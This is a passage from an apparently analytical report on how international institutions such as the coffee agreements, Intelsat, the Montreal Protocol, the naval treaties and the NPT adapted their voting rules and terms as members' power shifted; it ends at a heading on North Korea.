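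Every strategy has both succeeded and failed, and the contributors did not choose their cases at random, so the collection can't show which strategy works best. Some contributors found that combining strategies worked well. A challenger can buy off a few defenders of the existing terms and then put pressure on the rest, as the United States did over trade in services at the WTO. It can also shame the defenders while directly addressing the commitment problem, by reassuring them that it won't keep demanding more.

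Kruck and Zangl point out that declining powers also challenge existing terms. After India's rise, for example, the United States pressed it to accept larger climate commitments than the Kyoto Protocol had required.

### When a weak member can hold out

Formal voting rules may have little effect on everyday bargaining. Schneider (2011), in *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations*, examined how EU members divide benefits. In routine periods, the outcome depended mostly on the members' political and economic leverage and less on the formal allocation rules, so weak states did poorly. They did better during enlargement because every existing member has to approve a new one. A state that expected to lose money or influence could threaten to block the talks until the others compensated it.

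Yearly updates to votes in the EU Council may therefore matter less than they appear to. A state whose vote share grows by a percentage point may receive no more than before, while a small state can gain a lot from a veto over one important decision. Schneider's result also shows a drawback of starting a regime with the keenest states and admitting others in sequence. If admission requires unanimity, each new round gives every existing member, including a declining founder, another chance to demand payment.

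Schneider's weak EU members and Lipscy's dissatisfied powers both gain from threats. Lipscy's states threaten to leave, which requires an alternative to the organization, while Schneider's threaten to block a decision that the other members want. A veto, which weak members value as insurance at the founding, gives a declining founder this second kind of leverage even after its outside options have worsened.

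### How much weight a founder needs

Druschke and Nievas dispute the argument, often made by large contributors, that they would leave or pay less without extra votes. Most UN bodies give each state one vote, yet rich countries have stayed in them. Over the past half-century, rich countries' contributions have risen as a share of their GDP, while poorer countries' have fallen. At the IMF and the World Bank, where larger contributions bring more votes, the poorest countries pay in more relative to their economies than the richest do. The richest countries, with a fifth of the total population, hold close to 70 percent of IMF votes.

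They find that one percent of IMF votes costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much, relative to GDP, as it costs the richest fifth. For the World Bank, the ratio is about 21. These ratios mostly reflect differences in economic size rather than a surcharge on the poor. Suppose two countries each pay 0.5 percent of GDP and receive votes in proportion to their payments, and one economy is 26 times the size of the other. One percent of the votes costs both countries the same number of dollars, which is 26 times as large a share of the smaller country's GDP. The finding that poor countries contribute a larger share of their GDP overall is better evidence of unfair terms.

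The UN comparison is informative but doesn't settle the argument, because the United States stayed in the UN partly on special terms. The five permanent members of the Security Council have vetoes, and a ceiling on assessments, adopted largely under American pressure, keeps the American contribution below what the normal formula would require. Rich states can also attach conditions to their voluntary contributions, which gives them control without votes. The United States did leave UNESCO, where it had no extra votes.

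Druschke and Nievas also give evidence that votes may influence lending. About 70 percent of lending by the World Bank's main arm has gone to countries aligned with the G7, while those countries have 52 percent of the developing world's population. They present this as a consistent association, not as proof that votes direct the money.

Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2021), in *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, a preliminary draft, model how much influence by a dominant state the other members will tolerate. An organization's staff recommend projects, and the members vote on them. The dominant state cares only about a project's political value to itself, while the other members care only about the project's value for development. The staff want as many projects as possible but don't like to lose votes, so they check how the dominant state is inclined to vote before recommending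 a project.

If the dominant state has a share α of the votes and a project needs a share t, the project needs (t − α)/(1 − α) of the other members' votes when that state supports it, and t/(1 − α) when it doesn't. With simple majority rule:

| Dominant state's share of votes | Others' votes needed if it is in favor | Others' votes needed if it is opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 16% | 40% | 60% |
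| 30% | 29% | 71% |
| 45% | 9% | 91% |

The second row is close to the American position in the World Bank, and the third to its position in the Inter-American Development Bank. As α rises, the staff recommend more projects that the dominant state likes, and the average development value of those projects falls. The other members accept some of this in return for the dominant state's money and the staff's advice, but they do better to leave if its share of the votes grows too large. The dominant state should therefore want a large share, but not one that drives the others away.

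Malis and colleagues also conclude from their model that an organization can keep all its members only if its staff are moderately good at their jobs. If staff can judge projects accurately, members follow their advice, and the dominant state's votes matter less. If staff are accurate enough, that state may no longer find it worthwhile to stay. This can be reconciled with the finding that organizations with large secretariats are less likely to die, because a large staff is not necessarily an expert one, and an organization can outlive the departure of its most powerful member. But the model hasn't been tested, and it assumes that the dominant state gets no benefit from good development projects. A dominant state that cared even a little about the organization's official purpose would tolerate better staff.

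The result about expertise also depends on the voting rule. Malis and colleagues assume that the dominant state can't block a project by itself. That holds under simple majority rule if its share is below half, but not under the IMF's special majority. If t is 85 percent and α is 16.5 percent, a proposal that the dominant state opposes would need about 102 percent of everyone else's votes. The members therefore can't act on even the best staff advice without that state's agreement. A special majority protects a founder from expert staff as well as from rising members, at least on the decisions it applies to.

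Rising powers seem to value the same protection when they found organizations. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015, and according to Druschke and Nievas, it holds 26.1 percent of the bank's votes, enough to block major decisions alone.

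## Case histories: coffee, satellites and the ozone layer

Some leading states have accepted new terms that weakened their own position. Brazil did so in the coffee agreements, and the United States in Intelsat, the organization that ran the first global satellite network. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the largest users of those chemicals gave up a voting rule that favored them. These cases show how such clauses operated and what else helped the members agree, but not how often such clauses work, because the members rewrote the terms in all three.

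### Coffee: quotas with an expiry date

By the early 1960s the world was growing far more coffee than it would buy at a price growers could live on. The average wholesale price fell from about 79 cents a pound in 1954 to less than 35 cents in 1962, according to *The International Coffee Agreement* by Bilder, a member of the American delegation to the 1962 talks. A coffee tree takes three to five years to bear fruit and then produces for another 25 to 40, so growers who had planted when prices were high kept harvesting after prices collapsed. More than twelve countries earned 30 to 80 percent of their foreign exchange from coffee.

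The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 tried to support prices by limiting exports. Each exporting country received a basic quota. Brazil's was 18 million bags out of a total of about 45.6 million.

A larger quota gave an exporting country more votes as well as more sales. The United Nations' *International Coffee Agreement, 1962* (1963) gave exporting members 1,000 votes in total and importing members another 1,000. Each member got up to five basic votes. The exporters divided the rest of theirs in proportion to their quotas, and the importers in proportion to their average imports over the previous three years. No member could have more than 400 votes.

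*International Coffee Agreement* (Pichop and Kemegue, 2005) reproduces a table of votes from a 1965 US Senate report. Brazil had 346 of the exporters' votes, Colombia had 122, and a group of eight French-speaking African states had 89. Among the importers, the United States had the maximum of 400.

Important decisions needed two thirds of the exporters' votes and two thirds of the importers' votes, so Brazil and the United States each had enough votes to block one. The negotiators limited this power by allowing repeat votes. If three or fewer exporters, or three or fewer importers, had defeated a proposal, the other members could call a second vote within 48 hours. If two or fewer then defeated it, they could call a third vote within another 24 hours, and if only one member still opposed it, the proposal passed. Brazil could therefore delay a decision by itself, but it needed at least one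 other exporter's support to block one.

The hardest question was how to divide the quotas. African producers were taking sales from Latin America because their coffee was cheaper, had preferential access to the European Common Market, and suited the growing trade in instant coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their existing shares, while many African states wanted shares that could grow. Brazil, which had supplied about 36 percent of world exports in 1961–62, received about 39 percent of the quotas in the first division.

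Koremenos (2002), in *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?*, used coffee to illustrate her theory that states can choose an agreement's length and renegotiation rules to allow for shocks to their bargaining power. In 1962, it was fairly clear which way bargaining power would shift, but the size of the shift was harder to predict, because a frost in Brazil or a change in European tariffs could alter everyone's sales. The coffee agreement had a five-year term. Koremenos argues that the fight over shares would have been intractable without a time limit, because the losers would have been stuck with the result.

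The time limit probably also helped persuade the United States to join, though it disliked cartels in principle. The US government feared that unstable coffee prices would wreck the economies of its Latin American allies during the Cold War, and it was willing to pay more for coffee for a while to prevent this.

### How Brazil's share fell

The members redistributed quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. By Koremenos's figures, Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent under the 1983 one. If the voting formula of 1962 had still applied, this would have cut Brazil's votes from about 338 to about 267, below the third it needed to block an important decision by itself, even on the first vote.

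The rising producers couldn't impose these changes. According to the United Nations record, the 1968 agreement could enter into force provisionally only with members that held at least 80 percent of the exporters' votes and 80 percent of the importers' votes. Brazil had well over a fifth of the exporters' votes, so no new agreement could take effect without it. But if the talks failed, the quotas would lapse and every exporter would lose the higher price.

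Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, estimates that the agreement raised coffee prices 75 percent above the level that competition among exporters would have produced. This moved about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries. If we assume, as a rough approximation, that the exporters shared this gain in proportion to their quotas, Brazil would receive $4.7 billion a year at its old share and $3.7 billion at its new one. Giving up $1 billion a year would therefore be worthwhile for Brazil if the alternative was to lose the whole $4.7 billion.

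The expiry date forced the exporters to bargain, but it probably wouldn't have held them together without this shared gain. By contrast, a sugar agreement of the same period set quotas for only the first three years of its five-year term, and they lapsed in 1961 when the members failed to agree on new ones.

Latin American coffee producers made short-term pacts in 1957 and 1958, and a wider group of exporters made one in 1959, all with limited success. The total quotas of 1959 were too high to affect prices much, some members exceeded even those, and no importing country had joined to help detect the excess. The 1962 agreement included importing countries, which required a certificate of origin with each shipment from a member. The Senate Finance Committee noted in 1965 that refusing coffee without a certificate helped exporting countries police their own quotas.

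The members could also relax the restrictions when they didn't need them. The 1976 agreement (text published by the Dutch government, 1976) had rules for periods when quotas were not in force. Members used this adaptive flexibility to deal with temporary changes in the market, and relied on the periodic renegotiations when the exporters' positions changed lastingly.

### Why the coffee quotas ended

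The quotas ended on 4 July 1989. One problem was that exporters sold surplus coffee at a discount to importing countries that had never joined. Indonesian coffee cost members an average of 109 cents a pound between 1981 and 1988, while non-members paid 56. Importing members resented this. The exporters were also divided again. Pichop and Kemegue report that producers with growing stocks, such as Indonesia, wanted a new division of the quotas, while Colombia wanted to keep the old one.

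The United States had also lost interest in supporting the system. The easing of the Cold War in the late 1980s is a more plausible cause than the fall of the Berlin Wall, which Pichop and Kemegue point to, because the Wall fell four months after the quotas ended.

Koremenos treats the end of the cartel as a success, comparing it to a medical treatment that stops once the patient has recovered. She argues that coffee prices had stabilized and the Latin American economies had diversified. That may be how things looked from Washington, but it describes the exporters' position poorly. Igami attributes four fifths of the subsequent fall in coffee prices to the end of the agreement.

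The coffee organization still exists. Its members made new agreements in 1994, 2001, 2007 and 2022, and the UK government's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2024) describes its aim as developing the coffee sector in a "market-based environment". Governments can easily comply with such an agreement because it no longer restricts what they sell. The limited terms of the earlier agreements helped the regime adjust to the rise of new exporters for about a quarter of a century, but they could not keep the United States paying for a system it no longer wanted.

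### Intelsat: American control for a limited time

The United States played a more direct role in founding Intelsat. In the early 1960s it had a large lead in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. It chose an international one, partly to win support in developing countries during its rivalry with the Soviet Union. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Forethought, the research organization that published this history, sees Intelsat as a possible model for an AI project.

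All sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted American control in 1964 in return for a promise to negotiate new terms later. American negotiators knew the new terms would probably be worse for them and tried to make the 1964 terms last as long as possible.

Each member's share of the votes equaled its share of the construction costs, which the members expected to total $200 million. They based these shares on expected use, which they estimated from telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over very long distances, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, which raised the American share further. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company set up under an American law of 1962, held the American votes and managed the network.

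Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1 percent, but this is almost certainly a slip for 61.0. The annex to the UK government's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the United States at 61.0, and the 19 shares in the list add up to 100 only with that figure. The agreement also limited later members to a combined 17 percent, taken proportionally from the founding members' shares. If later members held the full 17 percent, the American share would be 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 percent, still a majority. Starting from 60.1, it would have fallen to 49.9, below the guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent that Forethought also reports.

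| Members | Share of votes in 1964 | Share if later members reached their limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| European members | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Later members | none | 17.0% |

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone by simple majority. On fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and the charges to users, a proposal needed a share of the vote at least 12.5 percentage points larger than the largest member's. The United States could therefore block any of these decisions but needed allies to pass one. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the Europeans could block a proposal if they all opposed it.

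They couldn't always stop it for long, because if the members had not agreed on certain matters after 60 days, the extra votes needed fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The lower threshold applied to the choice of satellite for the first global network and to the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build it. The European members thus had some influence over the early network but could not prevent it. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

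### Replacing the interim terms

The 1964 agreement required its members to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and all parties had to seek a new agreement that would take effect by 1 January 1970. The new terms had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments, and give all parties a chance to help set general policy.

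The interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so this was a review provision rather than a sunset clause. The United States would therefore have kept its majority if the talks had failed, whereas the coffee exporters would have lost their quotas without a new agreement. The parties opened talks in February 1969 and held three conferences over more than two years. Japan and Australia offered a compromise in 1970 that became the basis for a draft, and the parties agreed on a text in May 1971. It took effect three years late, on 12 February 1973.

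The United States could have blocked the new agreement on its own. To enter into force, the agreement needed the consent of two thirds of the interim members, who together had to hold at least two thirds of the shares, and the United States still held more than half.

The new terms greatly reduced American control, as the text in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) shows:

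| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for shares | Forecasts of use | Actual use |
| American votes | 61.0% at first, with a floor of 50.6% | No more than 40%, however much it used the network |
| Important decisions | Largest member's share plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 on some matters after 60 days | At least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors |
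| Management | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Separate satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |

The new Board of Governors divided any votes a member held above the 40 percent limit equally among the other governors. If the United States held 50 percent and there were 19 other governors, each would gain about half a percentage point. That would increase a 1 percent share by about half, but a 10 percent share by only about a twentieth.

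The board's other way of reaching a decision limited the American veto. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could prevent any group from reaching two thirds. But on a board of 20, any 17 governors could pass a proposal regardless of their shares, so the United States needed three allies to block it. The coffee members had likewise made it impossible for the largest state to block a decision alone.

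The rules on separate systems were weaker. A member that wanted its own regional satellites had to bring the plan to Intelsat, but the assembly of member states could only make recommendations. The agreement still referred to a single global system, but it gave members a way to build alternatives.

### Why the United States gave up control

The review clause set a date and an agenda and publicly committed the United States to calling the conference. Refusing to negotiate would have broken a promise to its allies. But the clause gave the United States no strong material reason to accept worse terms, so other conditions must explain much of the result.

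Forethought's account suggests what those conditions were. The United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. It wanted satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same point on Earth and can work with cheaper ground stations. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, was working on a lower-altitude system that would mainly have served rich countries. By 1969 Intelsat had achieved global coverage with the satellites the United States preferred, so the United States, as the founder in the terms of the two-period example, had already taken most of the first prize.

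The United States also depended on other countries to make the network useful. They had to build ground stations or let others build them, and agree on radio frequencies in an international body where each state had one vote. A smaller vote share posed little danger to American security because the armed forces had separate systems for classified traffic.

The commitment problem in 1964 was also the reverse of the one in the bargaining models, where the founder worries that rising members will demand more later. The other members had to worry that the founder would refuse to give them more when the time came. The dated obligation helped with that problem, but it would have done little for a founder that feared its partners' future strength.

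Intelsat lasted another 28 years as an intergovernmental organization. It faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s. The agreement required it to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more.

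By then the richer members could buy the service elsewhere, and the end of the Cold War had removed one of Washington's main reasons for supporting a global network. The members privatized Intelsat in 2001. The permanent terms had worked well as American control declined, but the members no longer needed an organization of states to provide satellite links.

### The Montreal Protocol: faster cuts without new ratification

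The parties to the Montreal Protocol expected to learn more about the problem after signing. The treaty covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 industries used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and aerosol sprays. The first version of the treaty required industrialized countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could wait ten years longer.

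Article 6 requires the parties to assess these limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. They must convene expert panels to help at least a year before each assessment. The parties may then adjust the schedule for any chemical the treaty already covers. An adjustment normally becomes binding on every party six months after official notice, and national parliaments don't have to ratify it. A party that objects must either accept the adjustment or leave the treaty.

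In 1990 the parties used this procedure to replace the 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they moved up the deadline for industrialized countries to 1996. The treaty's requirements became much stricter within five years, whereas the Kyoto Protocol's became weaker before it took effect.

The faster procedure can only tighten or relax commitments that states have already accepted in principle. To add a new chemical, the parties must still use the older method, an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 they agreed on an amendment to limit hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that industry had adopted as substitutes for CFCs. The United States did not ratify it until 2022.

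### The change in voting rules

The parties to the Montreal Protocol try to agree on adjustments by consensus. Under the 1987 rules, if consensus failed, they could adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Rich countries used most of these chemicals, so a few large users could block a change even if almost every other state supported it.

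The treaty could still fail if large developing countries stayed outside it. China and India had not joined, and they expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerators. If those refrigerators used CFCs, they could cancel out much of the reduction elsewhere. The two countries' bargaining power came from the amount they might use later rather than their use in 1987.

At a 1990 meeting in London, the parties agreed to replace the consumption test with a double majority. An adjustment would still need two thirds of the votes, but these now had to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The parties also created a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and they promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

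Another flaw in the old rule was that the treaty itself would have changed the weights. Suppose industrialized countries use 850 units of CFCs and developing countries use 150, so the industrialized countries' share of consumption is 85 percent. If they cut their use to 100 while the others increase theirs to 200, their share falls to a third. Once they stop using CFCs, it falls to zero. Under the consumption test, the countries that cut fastest would have lost their influence to those that still used the chemicals.

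Vote weights that update can thus reward the behavior a regime is trying to end. Intelsat didn't have this problem because its members wanted one another to use the network more. The double majority avoided it by giving each group of countries fixed protection. The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so they have never used the rule in a vote. It may still have affected the bargaining, because each group knew that the other couldn't outvote it.

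### How much the ozone treaty's design mattered

Conditions were unusually favorable for the industrialized countries. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits over the following century and beyond, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, its benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. These long-range estimates are very uncertain, but the benefits would have exceeded the costs even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

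Industry had reasons to cooperate too. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to sell the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The parties could therefore accept each new deadline without expecting to give up refrigeration. The expert panels helped by identifying which uses had practical substitutes, but they couldn't have made a phase-out cheap if no substitutes had existed.

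The treaty's design probably mattered more for developing countries, which had less to gain from early action and less money to pay for it. The extra ten years and the fund made membership more attractive, as did the treaty's restrictions on trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members.

In the earlier repeated game, a member complied if its discount factor was at least one half. If the fund raises the annual value of complying from 3 to 3.5 and the trade restrictions lower the outside option from 1 to 0.5, that threshold falls to (5 − 3.5)/(5 − 0.5), or one third. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why changing the outside option can do more to sustain compliance than only providing for new talks. The coffee agreement, by contrast, made the outside option more attractive for importing countries, because non-members could buy the surplus at half the price.

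A later violation tested the treaty after China's economy had grown much larger. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one type of CFC had been rising since about 2012, although the parties had reported almost no production. A study in 2019 traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and air measurements soon showed that emissions had fallen sharply.

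Independent measurements revealed this cheating, and China's government had little reason to protect it. The illegal CFCs saved some foam manufacturers money but gave China no military advantage and little economic advantage over other states. The government could therefore enforce the treaty without worrying that doing so would help a rival overtake it.

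## Case histories: naval and nuclear arms treaties

Giving up weapons is riskier for a government than closing CFC factories, because those weapons would decide a contest if the treaty ended. When power shifts, a clause in an arms treaty may help members agree on new terms and stay, but it may also only delay a break or simply give members a legal way to leave.

### The Washington ratios

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had battleship programs that strained their budgets. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited each navy's tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of replacement ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio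 of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies. Aircraft carrier limits followed the same ratio, and the parties agreed, with a few exceptions, to start no new capital ships for ten years.

Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of the American total rather than 60. Its planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. The United States would have 1.43 times Japan's tonnage if Japan were allowed 70 percent, and 1.67 times if it were allowed 60. To make the lower figure acceptable, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen bases on many of their Pacific islands, so an American fleet would have had to fight far from a dockyard.

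Article XXI of the treaty contained two review provisions. Any party could call a conference if it thought changed circumstances affected its naval security, but the parties could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement. The United States also had to convene a conference eight years after the treaty took effect to consider technical and scientific developments. Under Article XXII, a party at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended.

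The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to remain in force until at least 31 December 1936. Any party could end it for all five by giving two years' notice, and the parties then had to meet within a year. These terms included no rule for changing the tonnage ratios.

### Better terms for Japan in 1930

The powers met again in London in 1930, a year before the conference on technical developments was due. The United States, Britain and Japan extended the limits to smaller warships, as the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows:

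| Type of ship | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's limit as a share of the American one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

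For the four new classes together, Japan's limit was about 70 percent of the American one. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers. It planned to have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers by 1935, which would temporarily leave Japan with 72 percent of the American tonnage in that class. The negotiators thus improved Japan's overall terms without changing the 1922 ratio. Many Japanese officers still considered the treaty a defeat, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed it through.

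Article 21 of the 1930 treaty was an escape clause, which diplomats called the escalator clause. France and Italy had not accepted limits on the smaller ships, and Britain worried about what they might build. If construction by such an outsider affected a party's security, that party could raise its own limit after telling the others how much it needed and why. The others could then raise theirs proportionately, so the members could respond to an outside threat and still keep their relative positions. If Britain had added 15,000 tons of destroyers, for example, the United States could have added 15,000 and Japan 10,550, which would have kept Japan at 70 percent of the American total.

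The parties used Article 21 in the treaty's last weeks. Japan wanted to keep 15,598 tons of old submarines beyond its limit, an excess of about 30 percent. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reports that the British did not find this very alarming. The Americans suggested that Japan use Article 21, and Japan agreed, citing the needs of national defense in the international situation rather than any particular foreign ship. The treaty had only two weeks left, but Washington cared more about the procedure than about the submarines. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the American reply that Japan could be the sole judge of its own security as long as it used the article, since the treaty provided no other way to raise the limits.

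### Japan's notice and the common upper limit

Japan gave notice to end the Washington Treaty on 29 December 1934, two days before the last date on which notice could end it in 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the treaty's ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. He added that Japan had no intention of expanding its navy. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, Hull (1934) expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

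The 1930 treaty required its parties to hold a conference in 1935 to frame a replacement. At that conference, which opened in London in December, Japan proposed the same upper limit for every navy. It hoped for a limit low enough that Japan would also have to make cuts. A limit of 250,000 tons of capital ships, for example, would have cut the United States' 1922 limit by 275,000 tons and Japan's by 65,000, making the two fleets equal.

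The Americans rejected Japan's proposal for a common naval limit on 15 January 1936, and Japan left the conference. Davis argued in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that equal navies would not make countries equally secure, because security also depended on distance, coastlines, bases and outlying possessions. A well-placed country with an equal fleet would be far stronger than it needed for defense. He also pointed out that a common limit was itself a ratio, of one to one. The United States proposed that every fleet shrink by the same proportion, which would have kept the existing ratios.

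Other countries besides Japan rejected the old system. According to a statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reproduced by the online archive ibiblio, only Britain and the United States were willing to renew the ratios.

### Why review did not save the ratios

A review can produce new terms only if each party prefers them to the result of failed talks. If the naval talks failed, the 5:3 ratio would stay in force until the end of 1936, which suited the United States. After that, there would be no limits on fleet size, which Japan's navy had come to prefer. In the coffee talks, by contrast, failure would have hurt Brazil too.

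A naval race would have cost Japan and the United States a great deal, and a compromise, perhaps a Japanese fleet at 70 percent of American strength in every class, should have suited both better. Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, guessed that Japan would seek a compromise once the United States had built up to its treaty limits. The Japanese army and navy were already taking about 47 percent of the national budget, and he didn't see how Japan could afford to match the American fleet. But the United States hadn't yet built up to those limits, and Grew believed that Japan had based its policy on the assumption that it never would.

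Each side therefore seems to have thought the other would do badly without a treaty, which is the kind of misjudgment Fearon described. Grew's account of officers plotting against their own government suggests another obstacle, since civilian leaders might not have survived a compromise.

There was also a commitment problem, because a Japanese promise that parity would be its last demand would have been hard to believe. A larger fleet would have strengthened Japan's position in any later dispute, and its army had seized Manchuria in 1931 in defiance of earlier treaties. Davis said that the United States would not accept less relative security without better assurances of peace than it had.

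### The escalator clause of 1936 and its use in 1938

The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty in March 1936. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, limited the size of individual ships and their guns but set no total for any fleet. Each party had to announce its building plans every year and share a ship's details at least four months before starting work on it. The treaty would run until the end of 1942, and Japan and Italy could join at any time.

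The negotiators of the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 agreed on some changes to its terms in advance. The treaty limited capital ships' guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of the Washington Treaty failed to accept the lower limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose without new talks.

Article 25 was a new escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship above the treaty's limits, any party could notify the others that it needed to depart from those limits. The parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures small. Three months after the first notification, each was free to depart unless they had agreed otherwise. British officials feared that using the clause would bring down the whole system, according to a telegram published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

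In early 1938 the Americans and British suspected that Japan was building battleships above the 35,000-ton limit, but they could not prove it. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that they had no completely convincing evidence and relied instead on Japan's refusal to give information. France could not confirm the reports either, and it warned its partners about the consequences of a first departure from the limit, according to another telegram from the Office of the Historian. The suspicion was correct, as Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937.

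Hansard (1938), the record of debates in Parliament, reports that the three governments agreed in June 1938 on a limit of 45,000 tons, although Washington had wanted no limit and Britain a lower one. Britain announced that it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the present and hoped that other European navies would do the same. It signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day, and Italy joined the protocol to the main treaty in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

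Consultation thus preserved a limit when the strongest member would have preferred none. But the new limit was almost 30 percent higher than the old one, and still far below the size of the ship that had prompted the increase. The war that began in September 1939 soon ended what remained of the system.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's fixed ranks

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify, and no later gain in power can move another state into that group. India tested a device in 1974 and could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment approved by a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states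 and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the five to pursue disarmament. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) puts the membership at 191 states.

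The United States and the Soviet Union originally wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely. Italy and West Germany, which had the industry to build nuclear weapons, resisted giving up that option permanently. The compromise was a first term of 25 years, followed by a conference at which a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The decision would bind all parties without new ratifications. The conference could not choose to let the treaty lapse at once, so the provision was milder than a sunset clause.

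By 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty knew much more about how its bargain worked. South Africa had dismantled its bombs and joined, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on their territory. The 1995 conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. The non-nuclear members obtained a stronger review process, a list of disarmament aims that included a ban on nuclear tests, and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. They gave up the chance to make another extension conditional on progress, which they would have had in 2020 if the treaty had been extended for a second 25-year term.

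The five-yearly reviews, which traditionally work by consensus, have been a poor substitute. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed to agree on a final document. In 2026 the president of the conference produced four drafts over four weeks. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a disputed paragraph on Iran's breaches of the treaty. Russia, China and Iran then blocked a modest agreement to strengthen the review process itself. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes the president as calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The treaty still remains in force, because its members' obligations don't depend on a successful review.

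Governments have dealt with changes in power largely outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Japan and West Germany became much richer than some of the nuclear-weapon states but relied on American protection instead of building bombs. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rules, which let India trade in civilian nuclear technology without changing its status under the NPT. These arrangements reduced the pressure to change the treaty's fixed division between nuclear-weapon states and other states, and the treaty might not have lasted as well without them.

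### North Korea's exit

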